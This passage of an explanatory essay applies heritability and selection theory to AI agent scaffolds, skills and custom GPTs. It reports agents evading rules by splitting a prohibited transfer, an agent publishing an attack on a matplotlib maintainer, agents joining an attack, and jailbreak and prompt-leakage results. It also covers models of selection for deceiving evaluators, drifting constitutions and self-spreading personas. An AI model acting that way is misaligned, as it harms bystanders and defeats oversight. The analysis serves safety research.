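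Anthropic may already have the most useful data. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for individual and Team plans but at first kept it optional for Enterprise customers. Comparing how many people in each group stopped using the agent or changed the setting, before and after that date, would roughly estimate the default's effect. The groups differ in many ways, and administrators make some of the choices for Enterprise users, but both groups used the same agent.

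## Is safety-relevant behaviour inherited with the scaffold?

Most copied skills are nearly word-for-word the same as the original, but they may produce different behaviour for a new owner, who may run them on another model with other tools. If cautious and permissive scaffolds behave alike once copied, selection can change which texts are common without changing how safely agents act.

### Heritability depends on the population

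Biologists use heritability to describe how far differences between parents reappear in their offspring. For scaffolds, it is the share of the differences in a behaviour, within a given population, that is passed on with the copied artifact. A researcher could estimate it by measuring the same behaviour in many originals and their copies. If originals that differ by 10 points have copies that differ by 2 points on average, the heritability is 0.2.

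Suppose that half the scaffolds in a population make an agent ask before risky actions 10 points more often than average, and the other half 10 points less often. The choice of model matters twice as much, adding or subtracting 20 points. People who copy a scaffold run it on a model picked at random. The variance due to scaffolds is 10² = 100, the variance due to models is 20² = 400, and the heritability is:

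100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2

The heritability would be 1 if everyone used the same model, even if no scaffold had changed, and 0 if everyone used the same scaffold, because there would be no differences between scaffolds to pass on.

Heritability is a property of a population under particular conditions, not of a single skill or framework. It also doesn't measure how much a trait matters. Genes give people two legs, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because most differences come from accidents and illness. Similarly, if all users of a framework have the sandbox disabled, that could be the main cause of harm among them and still explain none of the differences between them.

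Breeders predict the effect of selection by multiplying heritability by the difference between the chosen parents and the average. If users favour originals that ask 5 points less often than average, a heritability of 0.2 means that the copies will ask only 1 point less often. The transmission term of the Price equation represents the loss of the other 4 points.

Shared conditions can make heritability look higher than it is. When one Claude Code user copies a skill from another, both probably run it on similar models, so their agents may behave alike because of the model rather than the skill. Biologists have the same problem with relatives who grow up in the same home. Researchers can separate the effects of scaffold and model by running the same set of scaffolds on several models.

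### Settings, instructions and weights

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, divides an agent into a model, a harness and an environment, and counts permission boundaries as part of the harness. To study inheritance, we also need to distinguish the parts of a scaffold that restrict the model from those that only give it text to follow.

| Layer | Example | Is it copied? | Effect of a new model |
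|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced settings | A disabled sandbox, or a list of allowed commands | With a framework or settings file, but usually not with a skill or persona | The setting stays the same |
| Instructions | "Ask before deleting files" | Yes | The line works only as far as the new model follows it |
| Dispositions in the weights | A tendency to refuse to write malware | No | The new model has its own tendencies |

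A disabled sandbox stays disabled under any model, but a careful model might never do any damage without one. Strict settings have a more predictable effect. An agent without network access can't upload a password file, whichever model it uses, unless the sandbox has a flaw.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the software enforces a classifier's decisions about which commands to block, but those decisions depend on the classifier's weights. Someone who copies the setting gets the approval step without any guarantee about the quality of its decisions. If Anthropic replaces the classifier, the same setting may block different commands.

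### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard, ran the kind of comparison that heritability requires. He tested the February 2026 versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered the same questions in four set-ups:

- In a direct call, the model received the question and answered it.
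- In ReAct, the model could reason, use a simple tool such as a calculator, and continue for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second instance of the model criticised the first answer, and the first instance could revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each separately and combined the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A sycophancy test checks whether a model gives the answer that suits the user's stated views. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

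With direct calls, 75.9% of the answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, and both effects were statistically equivalent to zero within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, which is about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 1.5% for the model and 15.1% for the benchmark. Most of the rest was variation between answers from the same model in the same scaffold on the same benchmark.

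Part of the loss under map-reduce came from missing answer options. Three of the benchmarks were multiple choice, and when the model split up a question, it rarely included the options in the sub-questions. Gringras tested five models on 200 questions with the options restored. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. People who use map-reduce this way would still get the worse answers, but the loss is poor evidence that the scaffold makes a model more willing to do harm.

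### One scaffold, opposite effects

The models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of answers in the sycophancy test that resisted the user's views. It omits Gemini because a different version had answered those questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
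| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Opus scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy with map-reduce than with direct calls, while Llama scored 18.8 points better. The average of those two changes is a gain of 1 point, and the pooled change for all five models is a gain of 0.4 points. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that map-reduce has almost no effect on sycophancy.

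Gringras suggests this may be because each model writes its own sub-questions under map-reduce, and these sometimes repeat the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's sub-questions did so for 50.4% of the items and Llama's for 25.8%. Final answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions repeated such details and 60.3% when they didn't. He found this pattern after the fact, and it may not be causal. Still, two people who copy the same map-reduce program can end up with different prompts, because the model writes some of them.

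The 20 rates in the table also allow a rough calculation of heritability. If every combination of model and scaffold counts equally, differences between models account for 79% of the variance, differences between scaffolds for 0.5%, and particular pairings for the other 20%. (The match with the overall figure of 0.5% is a coincidence.) If people copied these scaffolds and ran them on any of the five models at random, an original's sycophancy would barely help predict its copy's, so the heritability would be close to zero.

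Among Opus users, sycophancy rates range from 32.2% to 50.2%, and because only the scaffolds differ, heritability would be close to 1. Heritability would also be close to 1 among Llama users, but there map-reduce is the *least* sycophantic scaffold. If users selected against sycophancy, map-reduce would become rarer among Opus users and more common among Llama users.

Other behaviours may carry over better when the model changes. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA accuracy for all six models, by 1 to 38 points, so at least the direction of the effect would carry over from one model to another.

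### Why 0.5% doesn't settle the matter

A small average effect can come from large effects that cancel out, as on the sycophancy test. The average also depends on the scaffolds Gringras chose, which were simple, generic versions without memory, outside search or the long system prompts of commercial agents. Gringras did not vary permissions, so the study does not measure the effect of the enforced layer, where defaults such as OpenClaw's operate.

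The tests also consisted of questions, so they couldn't show whether a model would take an action such as deleting a file. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such answers are a poor guide to how agents behave. Models often change their answers after trivial changes in wording, and a test with unreliable results can't be a valid measure of safety.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents running on small models sometimes split a prohibited transfer into several permitted ones to give the user what they wanted, although nobody had told them to evade the rule. A questionnaire would probably miss this failure. The two models tested, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, failed in different ways.

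Another experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding* suggests that wording can matter more than architecture. Gringras built three chains that each made four calls to the model and differed only in how strongly the instructions emphasised looking for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on BBQ by no more than 4 points for any model. The most aggressive version lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Models became more likely to answer that the passage didn't contain enough information, even when it did. Similar instructions about misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 0.4 points for Opus and 18.7 for Llama.

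Gringras treats these results as descriptive because he did not run the statistical tests he had planned. But they are the clearest illustration of how instructions carry over between models. Every model received the same text, and its effect varied almost tenfold across models on one benchmark and far more on the other.

### Agents that can act

Scaffolds often make a larger difference when agents have tools. Yin and colleagues' study of simulated physical tasks, described earlier, found that the agent's design affected safety more than the model did. Gringras also cites Breunig and Sriraman, who concluded that system prompts shape an agent's behaviour as much as the model does.

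*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put the same models into several scientific agents and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. One attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting a request until the target model complies. It succeeded on 2% of requests when GPT-5.5 ran alone and on 38% to 60% when it ran inside an agent. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the rate rose from 10% to between 28% and 66%, depending on the agent. In another comparison, an agent called CACTUS lowered compliance by 20 points, while two others raised it by 20.

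*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also reports that safety varies substantially between frameworks running the same model. It attributes this to system prompts, the routing of tool calls, the order of the agent's actions, and permission boundaries. Someone who copies only the system prompt doesn't inherit the other three, and a comparison of whole frameworks can't show which factor made the difference.

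The model still affects safety when the scaffold stays fixed. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks in OpenClaw than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had notably weaker safety results. The best system in the study scored only 0.32 on a measure that combines completing tasks with obeying safety constraints.

Scaffolds may matter more for safety as models improve. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that the choice of scaffold had a greater effect on the safety of stronger models. With these models, the same task could lead to harm in one scaffold but not in another. If this pattern holds, selection among scaffolds will be able to act on more of the variation in safety between agents. The study also found that equally competent models could differ markedly in safety, so the weights will probably still explain much of that variation.

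### Are custom GPTs less safe than their base models?

If a builder's instructions affect safety, a custom GPT should behave differently from the model it is built on. Ogundoyin and colleagues gave their seven test prompts to eight uncustomised OpenAI models and concluded that custom GPTs are generally less secure than these models.

| Test | GPT-4 | Seven other OpenAI models | Custom GPTs |
|---|---|---|---|
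| Role-play | Failed | 3 failed | 96.5% failed |
| Prompt leakage | Passed | All passed | 92.9% failed |
| Phishing | Passed | All passed | 91.2% failed |
| Social engineering | Passed | All passed | 80.1% failed |
| Malware | Failed | 1 failed | 69.5% failed |
| Reverse psychology | Passed | 4 failed | 51.4% failed |
| "Do Everything Now" | Failed | All passed | 6.0% failed |

The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the plain models were newer. When Ogundoyin's team asked some of the custom GPTs which model they ran on, all those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The results are mixed when custom GPTs are compared with GPT-4 alone. They did much worse on phishing and social engineering, but most of them resisted "Do Everything Now" and about 30% resisted the malware prompt, both of which GPT-4 failed. Each plain model also has only one pass or fail result per test, although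 a model can answer the same prompt differently on another day.

Differences between custom GPTs are better evidence that instructions matter. If the seven results for each GPT were independent and followed the average failure rates, the chance that even one of the 4,248 fully tested GPTs would pass all seven tests would be only about 1 in 40. Twenty did, so some GPTs were evidently safer across the tests.

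Stricter or narrower instructions from their builders are the most likely reason that some GPTs passed every test while others failed every test. The model probably doesn't explain the difference, because both groups named the same two models, although models are often wrong about their own version and about half of the safest GPTs declined to answer. Someone who copied a safe GPT's instructions to another GPT on the same model would probably get much of the protection too.

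### When the model changes and the text does not

Builders can't keep the model fixed, because OpenAI automatically moves GPTs off retired models. An instruction that reliably prevented medical advice on the old model might work better or worse on the new one, and the builder may not notice.

A switch like this can change how safe every GPT is without changing which ones are safest. If a new model refuses harmful requests 10 percentage points more often in every GPT, the differences between GPTs stay the same, and selection can still act on them. Those differences change only if the new model responds more to some instructions than to others, as Llama and Opus did to map-reduce.

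Some scaffolds also reduce the effect of changing the model. In Gringras's sycophancy test, replacing Opus with Llama would have lowered resistance from 49.0% to 11.0% with direct calls, but only from 32.2% to 29.8% under map-reduce. OpenAI's new models presumably differ much less from the ones they replace than Llama does from Opus.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and helping builders move their work to plugins, which can hold the same instructions, reference files and connected apps. The standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026. Where builders migrate, the old text will be used in a new scaffold, which may have different tools and approval rules.

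Skills go through similar changes when people copy them to another agent and leave in the names of tools that only Claude Code has. Seddik checked 56 such cases by hand, and all were real. For example, a skill's confirmation step might tell the agent to use a Claude Code tool to ask the user a question. An agent without that tool might ask in ordinary text, stop with an error, or skip the step and continue, so the safeguard could be lost even though the file is identical to the original.

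### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026* that the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal, and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had reserved this task for beginners.

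The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and released its SOUL.md persona file, which is reprinted in Shambaugh's follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*. OpenClaw's default file already encourages an agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. Rathbun's version describes the agent as a "scientific programming God", requires *strong* opinions, and adds sections headed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

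The file may well have influenced the blog post's tone, but the post also went against parts of the file. It was about 1,100 words long, although the file makes brevity mandatory, and the file's "only real rule" includes not being an asshole. Someone who read the file beforehand could have predicted a blunt agent, but probably not a public attack on a named person.

The operator, rather than the file, gave the agent the means to publish. The operator had set up its accounts, told it to blog frequently and had it schedule its own tasks. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data but didn't stop the agent from publishing. If each post had required approval, the operator could have stopped this one, whatever the file contained.

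No outsider knows which model wrote the post. The operator reported switching between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked through their own websites. Even if he is right, the agent might have behaved differently because of the file, the rest of the scaffold, or a less cautious underlying model.

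The file's origin is also uncertain. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. If the agent wrote those lines, they result partly from its earlier behaviour, including its time on Moltbook. Anyone who copied the file would then inherit changes that one agent had made during use, much like the Lamarckian inheritance described earlier.

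All of this assumes the operator's account is true, which nobody has been able to verify. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. In the last two cases, the file would explain very little.

Heritability concerns differences between many agents, so it could not be estimated from even a fully verified account of this one, which became famous for what it did. Nobody has counted how many other agents ran with similar files, had their work rejected and did nothing unusual. Researchers can at least give the published file to several models, with and without the added lines, reject their code and compare how they respond.

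## Could selection among scaffolds favour misaligned agents?

A misaligned agent acts on goals that its users, or the people it affects, would reject. Most of the debate about whether selection produces such agents concerns whole AI systems, including their weights. Scaffolds are a narrower case, because copying a prompt or framework passes on only part of an agent's behaviour.

### Wild animals or dogs?

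Dan Hendrycks made the best-known argument for worrying in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, he argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions and that evolution usually produces selfish creatures. Animals evolve altruism mainly towards relatives and towards partners who repay it, and Hendrycks doubts that either kinship or reciprocity will hold between advanced AI systems and humans. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints, even if nobody wants that.

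Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for a narrow one. The broad definition, Lewontin's conditions, also covers dog breeding, which has made many dogs meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and they think this still describes AI systems. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems were to "go feral" and start copying themselves without supervision.

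They point out that domesticated does not mean safe, because people have also bred dogs to fight. The outcome depends on what the selectors want. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. But airline passengers die in crashes, and crashes make the news. Scaffold users often don't bear the harm, as when a custom GPT helps someone send phishing emails to strangers.

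The two arguments therefore need different things to be true of scaffold markets:

| What has to be true | Prompts and skills | Agent frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks: agents with weaker constraints get more copies | Doubtful, since skills with risky capabilities reached fewer repositories than expected | Unknown |
| Hendrycks: small advantages add up over many generations | Partly, since some chains of copying are long but most copies lead to no others | Weakly, since there are few frameworks and developers set the defaults |
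| Boudry and Friederich: people decide what gets copied | Yes, though often a whole catalogue at a time | Yes |
| Boudry and Friederich: people notice harmful traits and avoid them | Often not, when they copy in bulk | Partly, since users notice approval prompts more than their absence |

People control nearly all copying of scaffolds, so domestication is the better description. But unlike dog breeders, people who copy skills in bulk mostly don't examine what they are copying. Boudry and Friederich mention that early plant breeders, who knew nothing about genes, sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Scaffold users run a similar risk when a harmful trait is copied along with a useful one.

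In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when selection by humans would favour helpful AI. In their model, AI systems of the same lineage can all fail together, and humans help restore them. Helping humans slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but the lineage recovers better if humans give priority to systems that helped them. If humans can't tell helpful systems from selfish ones well enough, selection favours no helpfulness at all. Telling them apart takes effort, and people who make no effort share the benefits, so everyone has a reason to leave the checking to others.

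The model is about lineages of trained models, but the checking problem also applies to skills. Someone who reads a skill line by line and reports a problem protects everyone who might copy it later, but gets little in return.

### Harris's model of self-designing AI

A clever AI system might pretend to be docile while humans are choosing which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would need to be selfish already to do this, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how selection could favour deception without any such motive at the start. His model works as follows:

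1. A single program sits at the root of a tree. It designs possible successors, each with some probability, and they design successors of their own. Branches never rejoin, and no program returns to an earlier design.
2. Humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. This amount is the program's fitness, *f*.
3. If program *m* designs program *n* with probability *Q*ₙₘ, and *y* stands for the amount of a program, then *y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).
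4. Dividing each amount by the total gives each program's share of the population.

Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program has only one possible successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, humans have nothing to choose between. Harris therefore also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a fixed chance, *η*, of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only copies of itself. Under these assumptions, good designs never disappear, and average fitness approaches the highest level that the tree can reach.

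Harris next splits fitness into two parts, *f* = *f*_C + *f*_D, where *f*_C comes from a program's capability and *f*_D from deceiving its human evaluators. The two traits evolve independently. If the highest reachable values are 8 for capability and 2 for deception, average fitness approaches 10, which a program can reach only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible. If a locked honest program with a fitness of 8 and a locked deceptive one with a fitness of 10 start out equally common, the deceptive one will be about nine times as common after ten generations.

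This result follows almost directly from assuming that deception brings benefits and has no drawbacks. It could fail if evaluators caught deceivers often enough, or if deceiving people interfered with the work. Selection favours deceiving humans only where human impressions decide what gets copied. Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in a well-defined task instead. AI systems could still exploit flaws in the task, but they would gain nothing by fooling people.

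Scaffolds fit some of these assumptions, since skills that people copy exactly and never edit resemble locked copies. But people also combine files from several sources, which Harris's tree rules out, and the next version of a skill usually comes from a human author.

### Is a store rating the kind of evaluator Harris has in mind?

In the deception model, humans judge the AI system itself, and their judgement determines how many descendants it gets. Store ratings do judge the system itself, since users who rate a custom GPT have usually seen its answers. A GPT that flatters its users or hides its mistakes might therefore get better ratings. But ratings had almost no correlation with use among popular GPTs, so fooling the raters would probably have brought in few users.

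GitHub stars fit worse, since people can star an agent's repository without having used the agent, and star counts barely correlate with how often it is copied. An owner who buys fake stars is deceiving people, but the agent's behaviour plays no part in it.

OpenAI now rewards continued use in its Plugin Directory, and people keep a plugin if it seems to work. A plugin whose instructions lead the model to report success too readily might keep its users for a while, and its ranking would then bring it more users. Users who discovered the false reports would presumably remove it, so the advantage depends on how long the false reports go unnoticed. Nobody appears to have measured this.

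A misleading description can also lead people to copy a skill, as with the "seamless cloud backup" skill that stole passwords. A human author planned that deception, so selection did not have to produce it.

### Choosing models with an imperfect test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens when evaluators can measure only how good a model looks. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal, which is what the test measures, and a true value, which is how much good or harm the belief does in the world. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

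In the simplest version, the results depended mostly on the correlation between the two numbers, *ρ*. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2π

With no correlation, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 25% to 34.7% on average. With a perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs. How strongly the evaluators favoured high scores affected the speed of change but hardly affected the final share.

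Another version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average signal, so the test could not tell them apart. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. These two percentages are not directly comparable. The neutral cluster's average value was only slightly above zero, so some neutral beliefs probably also counted as deceptive, which would put the true starting share above 10%.

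The most elaborate version let evaluators update the test and get better at judging beliefs. Deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when Eicher combined both improvements with mutation.

The simulation contains no language models, users or scaffolds. It shows that selection by a poor test can make harmful traits more common even if nobody wants them. How poor a test a marketplace provides would have to be measured, and the correlation between a scaffold's popularity and the good it does is unknown.

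### Trading agents whose constitutions drift

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) ran an experiment with language-model agents. Each agent manages a farm and has a constitution, a short list of principles that works much like an instruction file. Half of the 100 farms grow barley and half grow hops, so a farm has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. It then gives some of the beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes each farm's decisions using that farm's constitution.

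In each round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them. The more a farm has invested in expansion, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits its constitution. After each round, the model revises every constitution in light of recent results. Before that revision, each farm has a 25% chance of getting one principle that the model writes from scratch, which may replace an old one.

Chassang tested four starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds each. Under the first three in the table, farms were to give at least half of their beer to humans. Under the pragmatic one, they were to give half if the trading partner also promised to share, and 30% otherwise.

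| Starting constitution | Rule about trading partners | Beer given to humans | Share of all beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | None | 2,371 | 13.9% |
| Altruistic enforcer | Reject those who won't promise humans at least 40% | 3,412 | 21.6% |
| Norm enforcer | Also reject those who are not selective about their own partners | 3,472 | 26.7% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | Apply these rules in full only while farms give over 40% on average | 4,334 | 33.0% |

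Alignment declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with one of the first three gave humans only about 6% of their beer. In most constitutions, the rules about sharing got weaker, acquired conditions, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds, without the text becoming openly selfish. The final texts often still mentioned humans.

The pragmatic constitution did best, though with ten runs the evidence for its advantage in total beer is only moderate (*p* ≈ 5%). Chassang arrived at it by working out why strict enforcers fail. In a simplified model with *N* farms, where enforcers give away a share *s* of their beer and refuse to trade with selfish farms, he calculated how often a single newcomer takes over the whole population. The ratio is:

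chance for an enforcer among selfish farms / chance for a selfish farm among enforcers = (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)

With ten farms and enforcers who give away half, the ratio is 1/512. Strict enforcers can keep out a few selfish farms, but once selfish farms are common enough, the enforcers have few partners left and still give away their beer. Pragmatic enforcers do better because they share less and trade more freely when they are in the minority.

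The decline could come from selection, because generous farms won fewer new farms, from the model rewriting the constitutions to improve performance, or from both. The rewriting belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The published totals don't separate the two effects. If Chassang assigned new farms at random, that would remove the selection, and any remaining decline would come from the rewriting.

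Chassang built the conflict between sharing and growth into the game, since every barrel given to humans is one less for expansion. Careful scaffolds don't necessarily spread less, as Claude Code's popularity before auto mode suggests. Successful farms also expand automatically, whereas people choose which scaffolds to copy. The rewriting in the experiment is more realistic, because OpenClaw agents can edit their own persona files. The experiment is a good reason to check whether cautious rules in those files weaken over months of use.

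### Can misaligned values spread through text?

An agent's memory could also carry values from one instance of a model to the next without any user choosing them. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives the example of an AI system that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually this has little effect, but sometimes the system leaves a note in long-term memory that makes later instances more likely to object too. Values that involve gaining long-term influence would be especially likely to spread this way, because an instance that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Tests before release could miss the problem because it might appear only after many changes to the memory.

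A critic replied in a published exchange that selection among text memories is likely to be weaker and more benign than selection in training. If training has not made a model seek power, text memories probably won't either. They leave the model's weights unchanged, and the critic doubted that even a deliberate search could find a text that turns a current model into a schemer. Memories that help an agent in the short term should also outcompete memories that serve a long-term plan. On this view, sloppy work and cheating would spread well before any desire for power.

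A defender of the argument answered that deployed agents have more reason to think about the future than agents in training, because their work persists and later instances can continue it. The defender agreed that good results in training lower the risk, but maintained that the risk still matters.

The critic's case is fairly strong for scaffolds that people copy. Much of an agent's behaviour still depends on the weights, and people seldom edit the skills they copy, so selection has little chance to build a complicated scheme from small changes. The case is weaker for agents that keep rewriting their own memory, since they can produce many new variants without human edits.

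Redwood Research's 2026 *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls this kind of spread the most plausible near-term way for an AI system to become consistently hostile to its developers' aims, though still quite unlikely with current systems. Of the company reports it examined, only Anthropic's for Claude Mythos discussed the risk explicitly. Anthropic was not worried, mainly because it thought Mythos was too poor at long, secret plans to spread misalignment unnoticed. Redwood largely agreed, but expected that reason to stop applying soon.

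Redwood mentions the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of a trait that spread during use. In a larger case in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* adds that they had reduced safeguards. The incident makes it much harder to dismiss the idea that text can spread bad conduct between agents, but it is not evidence about marketplace selection, because it involved no store and no users choosing what to copy.

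### Careless, ingratiating and self-spreading agents

A scaffold could make an agent misaligned in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is very different:

- A careless agent takes risks without checking, but has no harmful aim.
- An ingratiating agent tries to please users or keep them coming back, even when this is bad for them.
- A self-spreading agent acts to get its own text or persona copied.

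There is little direct evidence that being careless makes a scaffold more likely to be copied. Careless scaffolds are common, but the known causes are users changing their own settings and companies changing defaults. Skills with risky capabilities seem to spread less than others.

In the best-known case of a sycophantic AI system, the sycophancy came from the model's weights rather than a scaffold. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI assistance, reports that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that its safety team considered too flattering, and that users who tested it came back more often. Scaffolds can also make a model more or less sycophantic, so a ranking based on continued use could reward flattering ones. There appears to be no study of whether people keep or copy flattering custom GPTs, personas or plugins more than blunt ones.

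The closest thing to a self-spreading scaffold is a "seed", a short prompt meant to bring out a particular AI persona. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes personas that formed close relationships with users, who then posted seeds online. Nearly all of these personas started in some version of ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, but users fairly often moved them to other models, and the AI often seems to have suggested this. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that the personas began a joint "project" with the user in about 30% of cases.

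A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that this may be misguided altruism rather than parasitism, because the personas claim to be sentient and users may believe they are helping them. For selection, the users' motive matters less than whether seeds containing requests to be copied are copied more than other seeds, which nobody seems to have measured. *Persona Parasitology* takes a step towards a test by considering what the comparison with parasites would predict.

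Human users still limit how harmful such a text can become, because people are unlikely to recommend a skill that wrecks their computer. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argues that this limit disappears when ideas spread mainly between AI systems, since an idea can then do well even if it ruins the humans it affects. If agents picked their own skills, scaffolds would spread more in this way. *Mind Viruses* (2026) deliberately selects for spreading by having a model repeatedly revise prompts so that an idea passes more easily from one agent to the next. No comparable measurement appears to exist for the prompts and skills that people ordinarily copy.

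## Can store operators and auditors change what spreads?

Users can choose only from the scaffolds that somebody makes available. Stores and employers can remove a scaffold, rank it lower, or demand changes before they list it. OpenAI is now retiring all custom GPTs, including the ones people like.

### The retirement of custom GPTs

Personal accounts had lost the ability to create or publish custom GPTs by 18 August 2026. On 11 September, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), the company announced a schedule for the shared workspaces of its Enterprise customers:

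- **22 September:** Builders can start migrating GPTs to plugins.
- **26 October:** Affected workspaces can no longer create GPTs. This cutoff went ahead as planned.
- **11 December:** Standard retirement.
- **11 February 2027:** Retirement for workspaces with an approved deferral. OpenAI later gave the same date to workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, which can still create GPTs.

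The schedule also affects people outside these workspaces. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT follows the dates of the workspace where it was created, even for users with personal accounts. OpenAI's help pages tell customers on other plans to follow the notice for their own account. The November notice described in enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) also gives 11 December, and Blanco's *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (2026) still gave that date on 2 December.

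Builders can keep some parts of a GPT when they migrate it, according to the notice and Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026).

| Part of a custom GPT | What happens in the move to a plugin |
|---|---|
| Instructions | They become a skill inside the plugin |
| Reference files | They can move with the instructions |
| Connected apps | They can become part of the plugin |
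| Custom actions | The builder often has to rebuild them, using a supported connector or an MCP server (a program that offers tools to models through a common standard) |
| Conversation starters | They may not transfer |
| Past conversations | Users can still read them, but they may not move to the plugin |
| Access for other people | The builder has to share the plugin again |

Few GPTs connected to outside services in 2024, so most builders probably have no actions to rebuild. But over half of the dozen GPTs with the most conversations did connect to them. If that is still true, some of the most popular GPTs will take the most work to migrate.

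Losing users may be a bigger problem. A builder can either submit the new plugin to OpenAI's public directory and risk rejection, or send people a ZIP file to upload themselves. By 18 November, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about access after migration had 112 replies.

### Why retirement is not a test of merit

A custom GPT leaves an official descendant only if its builder migrates it. Its fitness in the Price equation is therefore 1 if the builder does so and 0 if the builder has changed jobs or lost interest, no matter how many people use it. Those users can set up a ChatGPT project with their own instructions, but many will have to write them from scratch because the store hid the originals.

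Migration from GPTs to plugins can change which traits are common without any user preferring them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 GPTs contain a rule against giving medical advice. Conscientious builders may be more likely both to write such a rule and to act on OpenAI's notice, so suppose 60% of the GPTs with the rule migrate and 30% of the others do. That leaves 120 plugins with the rule and 240 without it. The share with the rule rises from 20% to 33%, and the whole increase is in the selection term.

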